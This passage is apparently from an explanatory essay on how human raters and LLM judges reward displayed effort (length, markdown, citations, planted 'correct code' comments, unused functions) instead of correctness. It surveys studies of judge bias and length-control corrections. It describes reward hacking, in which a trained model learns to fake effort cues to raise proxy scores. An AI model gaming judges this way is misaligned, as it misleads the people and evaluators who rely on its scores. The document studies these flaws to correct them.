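# When evaluators reward the appearance of effort instead of correct work

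## Why evaluators treat effort as a sign of quality

An AI system's answer can look like careful work and still be wrong. The people who grade such answers, and the language models that now do much of the grading, often have no quick way to check whether an answer is correct. They can see how long it is, how it is laid out, how many sources it cites and how many steps lead to its conclusion. These features often accompany good work, but a system can produce them without doing the work, and training on graders' scores can teach it to do so.

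Suppose there are two answers to the question of how many times a day the hour and minute hands of a clock overlap. One correctly gives 22 in a single sentence, explaining that the minute hand catches the hour hand once every 12/11 hours, and 24 divided by 12/11 is 22. The other incorrectly gives 24, but it fills a page with an opening summary, a paragraph on how clock gearing works, references to two books on horology, and a table listing one overlap for each hour of the day, with times to the nearest minute.

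The one-sentence answer is right, but the table is wrong in its two rows for eleven o'clock, morning and night. After 11:00, the minute hand next meets the hour hand at exactly twelve, and the table already lists that meeting in the row for twelve. Someone who knows where to look will find the mistake in ten seconds, but a grader with forty answers to read may well miss it. The page has the features that a hurried reader associates with care.

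A judge is a person or model that scores or compares answers, and an LLM judge is a large language model in that role. A reference-free judge sees the question and the answer but no correct solution. Much grading of open-ended work has to be reference-free, because nobody has written down the right answer to "review this contract" or "plan my experiment". Many judges use a rubric, a written list of criteria for scoring answers. A rubric for the clock puzzle that gave points for explanation, sources and presentation, but only a few for the number, would favour the page.

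Developers use scores like these to train models as well as to rank finished systems. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, each answer receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely. Researchers call the model in training the policy. People are too slow to score millions of answers, so developers often train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. Its score is a proxy reward, a number that stands in for the quality the developers want but cannot measure directly. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward without improving that quality, or while making it worse.

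An effort cue is any visible feature that suggests work, such as length, citations, figures, reasoning steps, or calls to a search engine or other tool. A display of effort, such as the clock table, is an effort cue that lacks either the work or the gain in correctness it suggests.

### The effort heuristic

Psychologists described the habit of estimating quality from effort well before language models were used to grade essays. Justin Kruger and colleagues named this mental rule of thumb, or heuristic, in *The Effort Heuristic* (2004). In each of the paper's three experiments, participants all judged the same thing, and the only difference was how long they were told it had taken to make.

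In the first experiment, some participants heard that a poet had spent 4 hours on a poem, and others heard 18 hours. The 18-hour group liked the poem more, rated it higher and thought a poetry magazine would pay more for it. In the second experiment, participants rated two abstract paintings by Deborah Kleven, *12 Lines* and *Big Abstract*. Half of them heard that *12 Lines* took 4 hours and *Big Abstract* 26; the other half heard the reverse. People preferred *12 Lines* when they believed it had taken longer, and tended to prefer *Big Abstract* when they believed the opposite. The stated hours influenced participants who called themselves art experts as much as they influenced novices.

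The third experiment comes closest to a judge's situation. Kruger and colleagues showed participants pictures of medieval arms and armour, and told half of them that the last piece had taken the blacksmith 110 hours and the other half that it had taken 15. Some participants saw a sharp image and others a low-resolution one. Those told 110 hours rated the piece higher, and the difference was larger when the image was poor, so people relied more on the hours when they could learn less from the object. A reference-free judge facing an unfamiliar question is in something like the position of the people with the blurred picture, although this is an analogy, since the experiment did not test judgments of AI answers.

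These results have held up only in part. *"The Effort Heuristic" Revisited* (Ziano, Yeung and colleagues, 2023) repeated the poem and painting experiments with people from Amazon's crowd-work site MTurk. The painting result replicated, but the poem result did not. A revised second attempt at the poem experiment, on the recruitment platform Prolific, gave mixed results. The FLoRA Replication Atlas, an index of repeat studies, lists no other attempt under *The effort heuristic*. The armour experiment therefore has no indexed replication, although it is the most informative about how people judge work when its quality is hard to assess.

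The effect may have held up for the paintings but not the poem because of how people judged them. Each reader of the poem was told one number of hours and had nothing to compare it with. The people looking at paintings saw two works and two numbers, so they could judge four hours against twenty-six, and at the end they compared the works directly. If that is the reason, effort cues should influence a judge more when it picks the better of two answers than when it scores one alone. Two experiments are too few to establish this, and chance could have produced the same pattern.

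What people infer from effort also depends on what they believe about the task. In two experiments, Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of great art and untalented artists*, prompted participants to think either that good art takes effort or that it takes talent. They did this either by stating the idea outright or by changing only whether participants first judged the quality of the work or the talent of the artist. Both methods changed what participants concluded from the same information about effort. Effort can even count against a work. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *The effort heuristic in little-c evaluations*, took twenty drawings from an earlier test of everyday creativity and found that people rated them lower when told they had taken a lot of effort, perhaps because a doodle is less impressive if it took a long time.

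The heuristic is more an inference than a reflex, and it depends on a belief that this kind of work requires effort. Most people probably believe this about research, analysis and technical writing. An experiment on design feedback, which is much closer to an AI system's answer than a painting is, is consistent with this. The experimenters showed 2,700 raters real feedback from crowd workers, with a note on how much effort or expertise went into it. The notes changed quality ratings by up to 21% from a baseline, and notes about effort had as much influence as notes about expertise. Signs of low effort lowered ratings more than signs of high effort raised them.

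That asymmetry bears on AI systems, because people tend to assume that a machine's work was easy. Heimstad, Wien and Gaustad (2025), in *Machine heuristic in algorithm aversion*, attribute part of the difference in how people respond to products with an AI label to this assumption of lower effort and creativity. An AI answer with visible signs of labour might therefore be judged more favourably than a bare answer. Sultana, Islam and colleagues (2024), in *Struggle Premium*, report a similar pattern for art. In their survey of 70 people, mostly students, signs of the creative process improved respondents' impressions of AI works. The evidence is weak, because they present percentages and averages with no comparison group that saw the same AI works without the signs.

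### A pause that passes for thought

The most direct test with a language model used only waiting time as the sign of effort. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 240 people in the United States a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each participant did three tasks, either creating something (a slogan, ideas for a classroom, a missing passage in an article) or working on advice (for instance, to a distracted coworker). Depending on the group, the first word of every reply appeared after about 2, 9 or 20 seconds, and the rest followed at the same speed for everyone.

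The server requested the model's reply immediately but held the text back until the assigned time had passed, so a 20-second answer used no extra computation. The interface showed a pulsing cursor and no "thinking" label, so time was the only cue.

On a seven-point scale, people rated the replies' thoughtfulness at an average of 5.76 after a 2-second wait, 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. Usefulness ratings rose from 6.19 at 2 seconds to a high of 6.44 at 9. The fastest replies clearly did worse, but Tan and colleagues go a little beyond their data when they describe a "sweet spot" at moderate delays, since the usefulness ratings at 9 and 20 seconds did not differ significantly.

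The effect was also small, about a third of a point for thoughtfulness, and ratings of trust, clarity and relevance did not change reliably with the delay. People sent about as many prompts and copied about as much text whichever group they were in. Tan and colleagues asked the 140 participants who had noticed a delay what they made of it. Of these, 43 described the assistant as thinking or processing, while 63 said the wait made little or no difference to them. Some of those who waited longest wondered whether their connection had failed.

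Two cautions apply when extending this finding to the grading of AI systems. First, the participants wrote their own prompts, so they did not all read the same text. Random assignment makes a systematic difference in quality unlikely, but quality could still have differed by chance. Second, the pause cannot affect an LLM judge that receives only the finished text. Only features of the text can influence such a judge, and researchers have studied length most.

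### When effort is good evidence

Treating effort as a sign of quality can still be reasonable. *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks*, a review that draws on psychology and AI research, defends the heuristic because, other things being equal, papers and books that took a long time to write and revise usually turn out better. The review makes an exception for moments of inspiration, which can produce excellent work quickly. For AI systems, a more troublesome exception is an answer that looks as if it was revised at length but wasn't revised at all.

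Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) offers an economic theory of when such marks are credible. In it, an employer cannot tell productive applicants from unproductive ones but can see how much schooling they have. In Spence's simplest example, an unproductive worker is worth 1 to the employer and a productive worker is worth 2. Schooling makes neither more productive, but each unit costs the unproductive worker 1 and the productive worker only 1/2.

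Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least *y* units of schooling and 1 to everybody else, so the schooling raises anyone's wage by 1. It costs unproductive workers *y*, so they enrol only when *y* is below 1. It costs productive workers *y*/2, so they enrol when *y* is below 2. If *y* is between 1 and 2, only the productive workers enrol, and schooling sorts the applicants perfectly even though it taught them nothing. If the cost for unproductive workers also falls to *y*/2, everyone enrols when *y* is below 2 and no one does when it is above 2. Employers can still see who has the schooling, but they can no longer use it to identify productive workers.

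A sign of effort informs an evaluator only if it is harder to produce without the work than with it. Writing a page on clock gearing by hand, with two book references, used to take an afternoon in a library, and the person who wrote it probably knew something about clocks. A language model can write the page in seconds, whether or not the page is correct. *Dream machine* (2026), an essay on the creative economy, describes the same change for pictures, where a photorealistic image that once took 100 hours now takes 10 seconds. Those figures are illustrative rather than measured, but the time needed has clearly fallen.

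Some cues stay hard to fake. The reasoning in the one-sentence clock answer is an example, because a reader can redo the division and there is no valid derivation of 24. But the reasoning is useful only if someone checks it. If a judge merely notices that an answer contains an equation, the equation is no better evidence of quality than a heading.

A little arithmetic shows how much a cue is worth and how it loses its worth. Suppose a judge has 100 answers, of which half are right, and that a list of sources appears in 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Then 40 right answers and 20 wrong answers carry the list. A judge who sees the list should raise the chance that the answer is right from 50% to 40 out of 60, or 67%. In general, if *p* is the share of right answers, *r* the share of right answers with the cue and *w* the share of wrong answers with it,

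P(right, given the cue) = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*w*).

A list of sources is weaker evidence that an answer is right when the questions are hard. If only 20 of the 100 answers are right, 16 right answers and 32 wrong ones include sources. An answer with sources then has a 33% chance of being right, which is higher than the 20% for all answers but still means it is probably wrong.

A list of sources becomes weaker evidence that an answer is right as more wrong answers include one. In the earlier example, half of the answers are right. If the share of wrong answers with a list rises from 40% to 60%, seeing a list raises the chance that an answer is right from 50% to only 57%. Once every answer has a list, 50 of the 100 answers with one are right, so seeing a list leaves the chance at 50%.

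A judge that keeps using the old rule does worse than one that learns nothing new, because it still treats the rule as informative. For example, a crude judge might accept every answer with sources and reject the rest. At first it judges 70 of the 100 answers correctly, and its false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts, is 40%. Once every answer has sources, the same judge accepts them all, so its false-positive rate is 100% and it is right half the time. Anyone who validated it on the first batch would have a sound test result, but the judge would be useless on the last batch.

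### Effort spent, effort displayed and correctness

An AI system's answer can easily have one of three properties without the others, though people usually don't distinguish them in everyday speech. Effort spent is the work the model did, such as computation, searches, or tests. Effort displayed is the work the answer presents, whether or not it happened. Correctness is whether the answer is right.

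Answers to the clock puzzle can combine actual effort, displayed effort and correctness in almost any way. A model might simulate a full day of hand positions, count the meetings and reply only "22", which is correct but shows none of the work. It might write the 24-row table straight off because one row per hour looks natural, which displays a lot of effort but takes little. Or it might search a dozen web pages, find several that repeat the common mistake, and report 24 with accurate references to all twelve. In that case the effort is real and accurately described, but the answer is wrong.

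Even among people, more work need not mean better work, and the person who did the work is a poor judge of its quality. In an experiment in *Work More, Then Feel More*, 35 participants each produced an advertising slogan under conditions that demanded either high or low effort. The high-effort group rated their own slogans at 4.84 on average, against 3.95 in the low-effort group. When 24 independent judges rated the same slogans on a seven-point scale, the averages were 2.54 and 2.48, a difference that chance easily explains. The study is small and slogans are an unusual product, but the extra effort raised participants' opinions of their own slogans without a clear improvement in the judges' ratings.

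Displayed effort, effort spent and correctness each need a different kind of evidence. Anyone can count the signs of displayed effort in the answer. To determine the effort spent, an investigator needs the transcript, which is the full record of the model's actions, including its tool calls and their results. If the model reports work that the transcript shows it did not do, it is overclaiming. Establishing correctness requires a known solution, a test or a competent check, even when the transcript is spotless. A judge who sees only the answer has good evidence of displayed effort but has to guess at effort spent and correctness.

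Many convincing wrong answers show no sign of effort. "24, because the minute hand passes the hour hand once an hour" has no table and no sources, yet many readers would accept it at once, perhaps more readily than the long version, because it contains so little to doubt. A judge that accepts it has made a mistake about how clock hands move. A high false-positive rate therefore does not show on its own that a judge is rewarding effort. To show that, an experimenter has to keep the work the same, change only the sign of effort, and check whether the score changes. Kruger and colleagues did this by varying the hours a painting was said to have taken.

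## Length and formatting

Almost as soon as researchers began using LLM judges, they noticed that the judges favour long answers. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues introduced MT-Bench, a set of tasks on which an LLM judge compares chat assistants. According to *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), their judges favoured longer answers, answers in a particular position and answers from their own family of models. AlpacaEval automatically ranks models by comparing their answers with those of a baseline model. *RainbowPO* (2024) explains that developers could raise a model's win rate on it by making the model's outputs longer. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Singhal and colleagues that reward models also prefer longer answers, as well as evidence that rich formatting sways both human and LLM judges.

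The problem persists in newer judges. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested for twelve kinds of bias, including length, and found that even strong judges such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet were highly susceptible to several. In October 2026 Google warned developers that LLM judges can favour longer answers and give too much weight to formatting, as reported in Lagonsin's *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (2026). But judges differ widely in how strongly they respond to length, and some do not favour it at all.

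### Five judges on the same pairs

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) measured these differences in five LLM judges and then tried to correct them. The tests ran between April and June 2025, so they do not cover the newest models. Each judge saw a question with two answers and replied "A", "B" or "tie". Soumik built the main answer pairs from 50 questions on mathematics, coding, facts, creative writing and following instructions, and designed each pair so that an unbiased judge would call a tie.

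Each formatting pair presented the same content in plain prose and in markdown, the notation chatbots use for headings, bullet points and bold type. The bias score is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose, so 0 means no preference and 1 means the judge always picks markdown. If a judge never calls a tie, a score of 0.76 means it picks markdown 88 times in 100. Soumik showed every pair in both orders to cancel out any preference for the first answer.

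To test the effect of length, Soumik used short answers averaging 64 words and expanded versions averaging 178 words, which added elaboration but no new facts. The score works the same way, and a positive number means the judge favoured the longer answer.

| Judge | Formatting bias | Length bias | Chose a complete answer over a cut one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 100% |
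| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 100% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 88% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 96% |

Headings and bullet points might make an answer easier to read. To check, Soumik and a volunteer each judged 30 of the formatting pairs, and they chose markdown 57% of the time. On the same pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it 97% of the time and GPT-4o 53%. The two people agreed on only about half the pairs, so neither version was clearly better to them. The sample is small, and one of the two readers was the study's author. Even allowing for the margin of error, though, the human rate is at most about 70%, well below Gemini's 97%.

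The preference also depended on the subject. Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown every time on mathematics and factual questions but showed no preference on creative writing. Soumik acknowledges that structure may help readers of technical answers, which would make part of the preference reasonable there.

Claude's length score of −0.12 over 50 pairs is a margin of six verdicts, which chance could produce unless nearly all the other verdicts were ties. It is safer to conclude that Claude did not favour longer answers than that it favoured shorter ones. Also, in 16 of the 50 pairs, the "expanded" version came out shorter than the original. Soumik scored those pairs by actual length, so the longer answer was the one without the padding.

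The last column of the table comes from a control for completeness. Soumik took 25 thorough answers, averaging 485 words, and cut each to about 40% of its length, ending at a full sentence. The longer answer in these pairs is better, and all five judges usually chose it. For Claude and GPT-4o, this is good evidence that content mattered more than length, since they gave padding no credit but still chose the more complete answer. The result is less informative about the other three because a judge that only counted words would also pass. But such a judge would have scored 1 on the padded pairs, and none of the three came close.

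### Which corrections helped

Soumik compared nine ways of running a judge, including a plain prompt as the baseline. One method asked the judge twice, reversing the order of the answers the second time, and recorded a tie if the verdicts differed. Another gave the judge a five-part rubric, and another made it reason step by step before deciding. A combined method used the rubric and the reasoning in both orders. The other four were repeated votes by one model, a panel of models from different companies, a prompt with a reference answer, and a fuller combination.

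Soumik mainly measured how often the models agreed with human votes on 400 comparisons from MT-Bench. The combined method raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement from 58.0% to 69.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 63.5% to 71.0%, and both gains remained statistically significant after Soumik corrected for multiple testing. Step-by-step reasoning alone brought Claude to 65.2%. The evidence for Llama's 4.5-point gain from the combined method is weaker. No method clearly helped Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4o, although a gain of less than four or five points could easily go undetected in a sample of 400.

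Some of these methods lowered accuracy on LLMBar, a set of pairs in which one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing. Asking GPT-4o to judge each pair in both orders lowered its accuracy from 73.4% to 62.3%, because each disagreement between the two orders became a tie and a tie is always wrong there. The combined method cut Llama's accuracy from 66.5% to 53.5%, barely better than guessing. Reasoning alone was safer and raised Claude's accuracy from 74.0% to 87.0%.

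Greater agreement with people did not always come with less bias. The combined method gave Claude its largest gain in agreement but slightly raised its formatting bias, from 0.68 to 0.73. Length bias moved towards longer answers in four of the five judges, including GPT-4o (from −0.04 to +0.28) and Claude (from −0.12 to +0.14). Reasoning alone reduced formatting bias to 0.49 in Claude and 0.60 in Gemini 2.5 Pro, but raised GPT-4o's length bias to +0.26. Soumik found no method that reduced length bias in every judge.

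One possible explanation is that the people who supplied the MT-Bench votes favoured longer answers, so a judge with the same preference could agree with them more often. The study did not test this. For formatting, Soumik recommends putting all answers into the same format before the judge sees them, which removes the cue.

### Rewriting an answer to reverse the verdict

*Auditing the Judge*, a November 2026 preprint by researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University, starts with cases in which LLM judges disagreed with people, whereas most studies of judges start with a list of suspected biases. It searches those cases for features of presentation that might explain the disagreement. It then takes cases in which the judge and people agreed, changes one feature of an answer, and counts how often the judge's verdict flips.

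The search covered 1,830 cases in which the human assessors were unanimous and the judge disagreed, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites*. Rewriting an answer as a comprehensive list reversed 28.6% of verdicts on average across the judges, and 39.4% of GPT-4o's. Focusing on implementation reversed 19.6%, adopting a professional tone 15.4%, using technical jargon 8.3% and using a narrative structure 7.9%. In a separate test, changing an answer's length reversed 36.6% of GPT-4o's verdicts.

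Any rewording will reverse some close verdicts, so these rates overstate the effect of each feature. But a narrative rewrite reversed less than a third as many verdicts as a list did, so most of the list effect must come from something other than rewording alone. That could include content as well as format, since someone who turns a paragraph into a comprehensive list may well add items.

GPT-4o showed almost no formatting bias in Soumik's test, but here lists reversed its verdicts more often than the average judge's. The findings are compatible because Soumik changed only the markup and kept the content the same, whereas a comprehensive list also suggests thorough coverage. A developer who tested GPT-4o with markdown alone would have concluded that presentation hardly affected its verdicts.

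### Apparent complexity in code

Code is a useful test because a program's appearance doesn't affect whether it works. For *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2026), Moon, Hwang and colleagues collected 200 beginners' contest problems in each of five programming languages, with one correct and one incorrect human solution to each. They removed all comments and asked LLM judges whether each solution was correct. Then they repeated the test after changing the code in ways that didn't affect its behaviour.

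Of the changes that made judges more lenient, the crudest had the largest effect. Moon and colleagues added the comment "correct code" at the top of the program. On Python programs, GPT-4o's false-positive rate rose from 36.9% to 49.0%, and Llama 3.1-70B's rose from 16.5% to 41.9%. By Spence's reasoning, judges should ignore the comment because it is as easy to add to a broken program as to a working one.

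Llama's overall accuracy rose from about 66% to 71% with the comment. Without it, the judge had rejected half of the correct programs, and the comment made it more lenient towards correct and wrong programs alike. Accuracy alone doesn't show that the judge also accepted more than twice as many wrong programs when the comment was present.

Random variable names also made judges more lenient. When Moon and colleagues replaced meaningful names such as "total_sum" with strings of 24 random letters, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's false-positive rate on Python rose from 19.3% to 31.0%. They suggest that judges may associate long, unfamiliar names with sophistication, although human programmers would probably find such code harder to read.

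Moon and colleagues inserted working functions that the program never used, to make the code look more complex. A single unused function had no consistent effect. On Python, it made GPT-4o stricter and Gemini 2.0 Flash more lenient. Adding more functions had a clearer effect on Gemini, the only judge they tested with more than one. Its false-positive rate rose from 36.5% with no unused functions to 50.3% with four and 53.4% with eight. Eight unused functions made the incorrect programs more than five times as long, so they acknowledge that Gemini may have been responding to length alone.

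Asking Gemini to write test cases before deciding made it only a little more robust. The "correct code" comment then raised the false-positive rate by 6.7 points instead of 11.7, and a single unused function raised it by 5.2 points instead of 6.7. But accuracy on the unaltered programs fell from 71.6% to 66.8%.

### How much length influences human voters

On Chatbot Arena, a public website, people ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. The site ranks models from these votes with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength, β, and predicts

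P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Two models of equal strength each win half the time, and a model that is stronger by 1 wins 73% of the time. To measure the influence of length, analysts add a term to the prediction:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γz).

Here *z* is how much longer A's answer is than B's, on a standardised scale, and γ is the length coefficient. A computer finds the strengths and γ that together best fit all the votes. Each one-unit increase in *z* multiplies A's odds of winning by e^γ. A γ of 0.25 multiplies them by 1.28, which raises A's chance of winning an otherwise even match from 50% to 56%.

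*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares the length coefficients of four voting sites. The coefficient is 0.33 for Search Arena, which covers models that search the web, 0.27 for Vision Arena, which covers questions with images, and 0.25 for Chatbot Arena. It is lowest, at 0.141, for the paper's own site, SciArena, where researchers vote on answers about scientific literature. In an otherwise even match, one unit of extra length would bring the longer answer 58% of votes on Search Arena, 57% on Vision Arena and 54% on SciArena.

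Zhao and colleagues conclude that length biases their voters less. The voters' expertise could be the reason, but SciArena differs in other ways. It asks models for plain text, uses another model to make the formatting consistent, and gives both competing models the same passages from research papers. The unit of length may also differ between sites. If each site uses its own standard deviation and SciArena's answers are all of similar length, one unit there is fewer words, so a smaller coefficient doesn't necessarily mean that each additional word influences voters less.

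LMSYS, the group then running Chatbot Arena, reported in *Does style matter?* (2024) that the ranking of models changed when it included length and markdown in the regression. According to Arena, the site's current operator, length was the dominant factor and markdown had a secondary effect. For most of Soumik's LLM judges, formatting mattered more than length. The measurements are not equivalent, since Soumik compared full markdown with none, while Arena voters saw whatever differences the models produced. But Soumik's two readers barely preferred markdown, and together these results suggest that LLM judges may overvalue formatting more than people do.

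### When the longer answer is better

A positive length coefficient does not prove bias, because a longer answer can contain more useful information. Zhao and colleagues examined 200 votes involving OpenAI's o3, the top model on SciArena, and found that it explained the papers it cited in more detail and covered more material than other models, both of which take more words. Missing detail was also among the most common faults in the answers that voters disliked.

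An experiment in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) illustrates how hard it is to separate length from quality. Seven models were given four kinds of writing task, sometimes with an added passage stressing the importance of performing well. Panels of three LLM judges compared the texts without being told which prompt had produced each one. They preferred the text written with the added passage in 76.8% of comparisons, excluding ties.

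The urged texts were longer on average, by 17 words for essays, 14 for summaries of grant proposals and 66 for reports on technical failures. They also scored higher on specific markers of quality, with deeper arguments in the essays and more concrete remedies in the failure reports. The judges' preferences followed word count at least as closely as most of these markers, so the experiment cannot show whether the judges were rewarding length or quality.

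The translations are more informative because urging the models improved fluency there without notably increasing length. The urged versions won 61.8% of comparisons, so at least some of the improvement needed no extra words. However, Zhou and Ackerman scored the quality markers with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which favoured longer answers in Soumik's test. Some of the apparent improvement in the essays and reports could therefore be length bias in the scorer.

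Longer answers also suit some tasks better than others. Fronset, a company that sells access to language models, reports in *Judge Length Bias Flips Direction Between Similar Tasks* that the answers its judges chose were shorter on average than the rejected ones in 17 of 22 tasks and longer in the other five. Chosen newsletter copy averaged 627 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), compared with 1,368 for rejected copy, while chosen document analyses averaged 6,009, compared with 3,480. A reader might reasonably want a short newsletter and a thorough analysis. The answers also differed in quality, so these differences in length don't measure bias.

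### Correcting scores for length

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues adjusted AlpacaEval for length in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024). Their regression predicts the judge's choice from the model, the question, and the difference in length between the model's answer and the baseline's. In simplified form,

P(model wins on question *x*) = σ(θ + *d* + φ*z*).

In this equation, θ is the model's advantage over the baseline, *d* adjusts for how well the question suits the model, *z* is the length difference, and φ is the judge's response to length. After fitting the equation to the verdicts, Dubois and colleagues set *z* to zero for every question and average the predictions. This average, the length-controlled win rate, estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

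Suppose a model meets the baseline on 100 questions, which all suit it equally well, so *d* is zero. On 80 questions its answer is one unit longer and it wins 56 times, or 70%. On the other 20 its answer is one unit shorter and it wins 6 times, or 30%. Its raw win rate is 62%. The log-odds of 70% are 0.85 and those of 30% are −0.85, so

θ + φ = 0.85 and θ − φ = −0.85.

That gives θ = 0 and φ = 0.85. When *z* is zero, the predicted win rate is σ(0), or 50%. The model appeared stronger only because it wrote the longer answer more often. Style control on Chatbot Arena works the same way, with additional terms for headings, lists and bold type. It ranks models by their estimated strengths after adjusting for these features and length. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a similar ranking that also controls for loading time.

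Adjusting for length raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. This is good evidence that AlpacaEval's judge had favoured length more than Arena's voters did. But those voters favour longer answers too, so agreement with them cannot show that the bias is gone. It also does not show that the ranking follows substance. *Style Outweighs Substance* compared LLM judges' preferences with more concrete measures of alignment and found no correlation.

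The regression also cannot distinguish padding from useful content. Suppose that in the example each longer answer was longer because it covered a case the shorter one missed, and the judge rewarded that coverage. The verdicts and the corrected rate of 50% would be the same, but the correction would have erased an advantage the model had earned by writing the more complete answer on 80 questions out of 100. Chatbot Arena's operators acknowledge this kind of problem in *Sentiment Control*, where they apply the method to emotional tone and caution that their analysis is observational and that a positive tone may itself go with better answers.

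Developers can still change a length-controlled score by changing the length of a model's answers. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one model's length-controlled score ranged from 23% to 29% depending on the answer length requested in its instructions. The researchers treat this as manipulation of the score. The model may also have written better answers at some lengths than at others, and the score alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

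A single coefficient also describes only the average response to length. If a judge favours long summaries and short advertisements equally strongly, the two effects can cancel to a coefficient of zero, and the regression corrects neither. EconoTimes reports that the regression in *Auditing the Judge*, which estimates the effects of several features, corrected about 31.8% of the preference shifts that the researchers attributed to bias.

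A correction fitted to one judge can also make another worse. If ties are ignored, the scores in Soumik's test imply that Llama chose the longer answer 72% of the time and Claude 44%. Bringing Llama to 50% requires subtracting 0.94 from the log-odds of the longer answer. The same adjustment would lower Claude's rate from 44% to 23%, turning a slight preference for shorter answers, which may have been chance, into a strong one.

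## Citations, figures and statistical detail

Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Search Arena* that voters favoured answers with irrelevant citations almost as much as answers with supporting ones. This suggests that voters did not routinely open the sources and compare them with the claims, although citations, unlike length, can be checked this way.

Search Arena works like Chatbot Arena, except that its models can search the web. It collected about 12,000 votes in seven weeks. Miroyan and colleagues added the number of citations to a Bradley–Terry regression and found that the citation count had a coefficient of 0.209. At that value, one standard unit of extra citations would raise an answer's chance of winning an otherwise even match from 50% to 55%.

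A language model split each answer in about 780 conversations into claims, read the web page cited for each claim, and labelled the page as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Either would give the answer about 57% of the votes in an otherwise even match. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

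Many irrelevant citations came close to supporting their claims. Some linked to a page on a related topic, and others to a page that supported a slightly weaker claim. A voter who clicked the link and skimmed the page might well have been satisfied.

The voters did respond to which sites an answer cited. With the number of citations held constant, links to technical sites, blogs and social media were associated with slightly more votes (coefficients of 0.06 to 0.07), and links to Wikipedia with slightly fewer (−0.07), perhaps because its articles are broad and can lag behind the news. Voters can see a site's name without clicking, but must read the page to learn whether it supports the claim.

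These results are correlations. Each irrelevant citation is attached to a claim, so an answer with many of them also makes many claims, and voters may have liked how much it covered. Labelling errors could also have made the two coefficients more similar. If the model labelled many supporting pages as irrelevant, the "irrelevant" group would contain good citations that voters had reason to reward.

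### Researchers judging scientific answers

The researchers who voted on SciArena, a site for questions about scientific literature, distinguished good citations from bad ones. Zhao and colleagues estimated a coefficient of 0.155 for supporting citations and −0.154 for citations that were irrelevant or contradicted the claim. In an otherwise even match, one more unit of supporting citations would raise an answer's share of the votes to 54%, and one more unit of bad citations would lower it to 46%. The number of citations had little effect, with a coefficient of 0.039.

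Zhao and colleagues put irrelevant and contradicting citations in one category, so contradictions alone might account for the negative coefficient. Still, the voters evidently noticed some misuse of sources. In a sample of 100 answers chosen to expose the models' weaknesses, contradicting the cited papers was one of the five most common kinds of failure.

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed 12,249 of the SciArena votes in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* and found that researchers preferred answers with more diverse citations but fewer citations overall. Because the voters are the same, this result does not independently confirm the SciArena findings.

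Hou and colleagues measure diversity with Shannon entropy,

H = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source *i*. An answer that cites four papers once each has an entropy of 2. An answer that cites the same four papers three times each has 12 citations but also has an entropy of 2. If nine of the 12 citations go to one paper and the other three papers get one each, the entropy falls to about 1.2.

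Their statistical method is a mixed-effects model, which combines effects common to all votes with adjustments for particular groups of votes. In simplified form,

P(A beats B) = σ(β₁*D* + β₂*C* + β₃*L* + β₄*U* + β₅*T* + *u*).

The capital letters are standardised differences between answers A and B. *D* is citation diversity, *C* the number of citations, *L* length, *U* the share of content that the other answer lacks, and *T* the average age of the sources. The β terms are the fixed effects, which describe the average response to each feature.

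The term *u* collects the random effects, which account for differences in how well models write answers overall and on particular kinds of question. They also let the effect of a feature vary by group, since researchers in one field may care more about diversity than those in another. The method assumes that each set of random effects follows a bell curve centred on zero. This pulls the estimate for a group with few votes towards the average, so a handful of odd votes cannot produce an extreme estimate.

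An increase of one standard deviation in diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 3.5). The same increase in the number of citations lowered it by 3.5 points (1.8 to 5.3). The citation effect is therefore better supported than the diversity effect, which is only just statistically significant.

The effect of citation count is slightly positive in one analysis of SciArena and negative in another, probably because Hou and colleagues hold diversity, length and content constant. Under those conditions, extra citations are mostly repeats of sources already in the answer, as in the example with 4 and 12 citations. A new source usually raises both diversity and count, so the negative effect does not show that researchers want fewer sources.

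Hou and colleagues found the same pattern in ResearchQA, a second set of scientific questions, although it supplied only 169 usable comparisons. Greater diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 11.7 points, and a higher count lowered it by 6.5. Annotators also penalised answers whose citations did not match their reference lists, for example where a number in the text had no corresponding entry. An increase of one standard deviation in these mismatches lowered an answer's chance of winning by 10.1 points.

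### Why the voters differed

Expertise is an obvious explanation for the contrast between Search Arena and SciArena. The first SciArena voters were 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training for the task. A researcher may recognise a cited paper and know without opening it that it is about something else. Search Arena was open to anyone, and its voters asked about topics from market analysis to entertainment.

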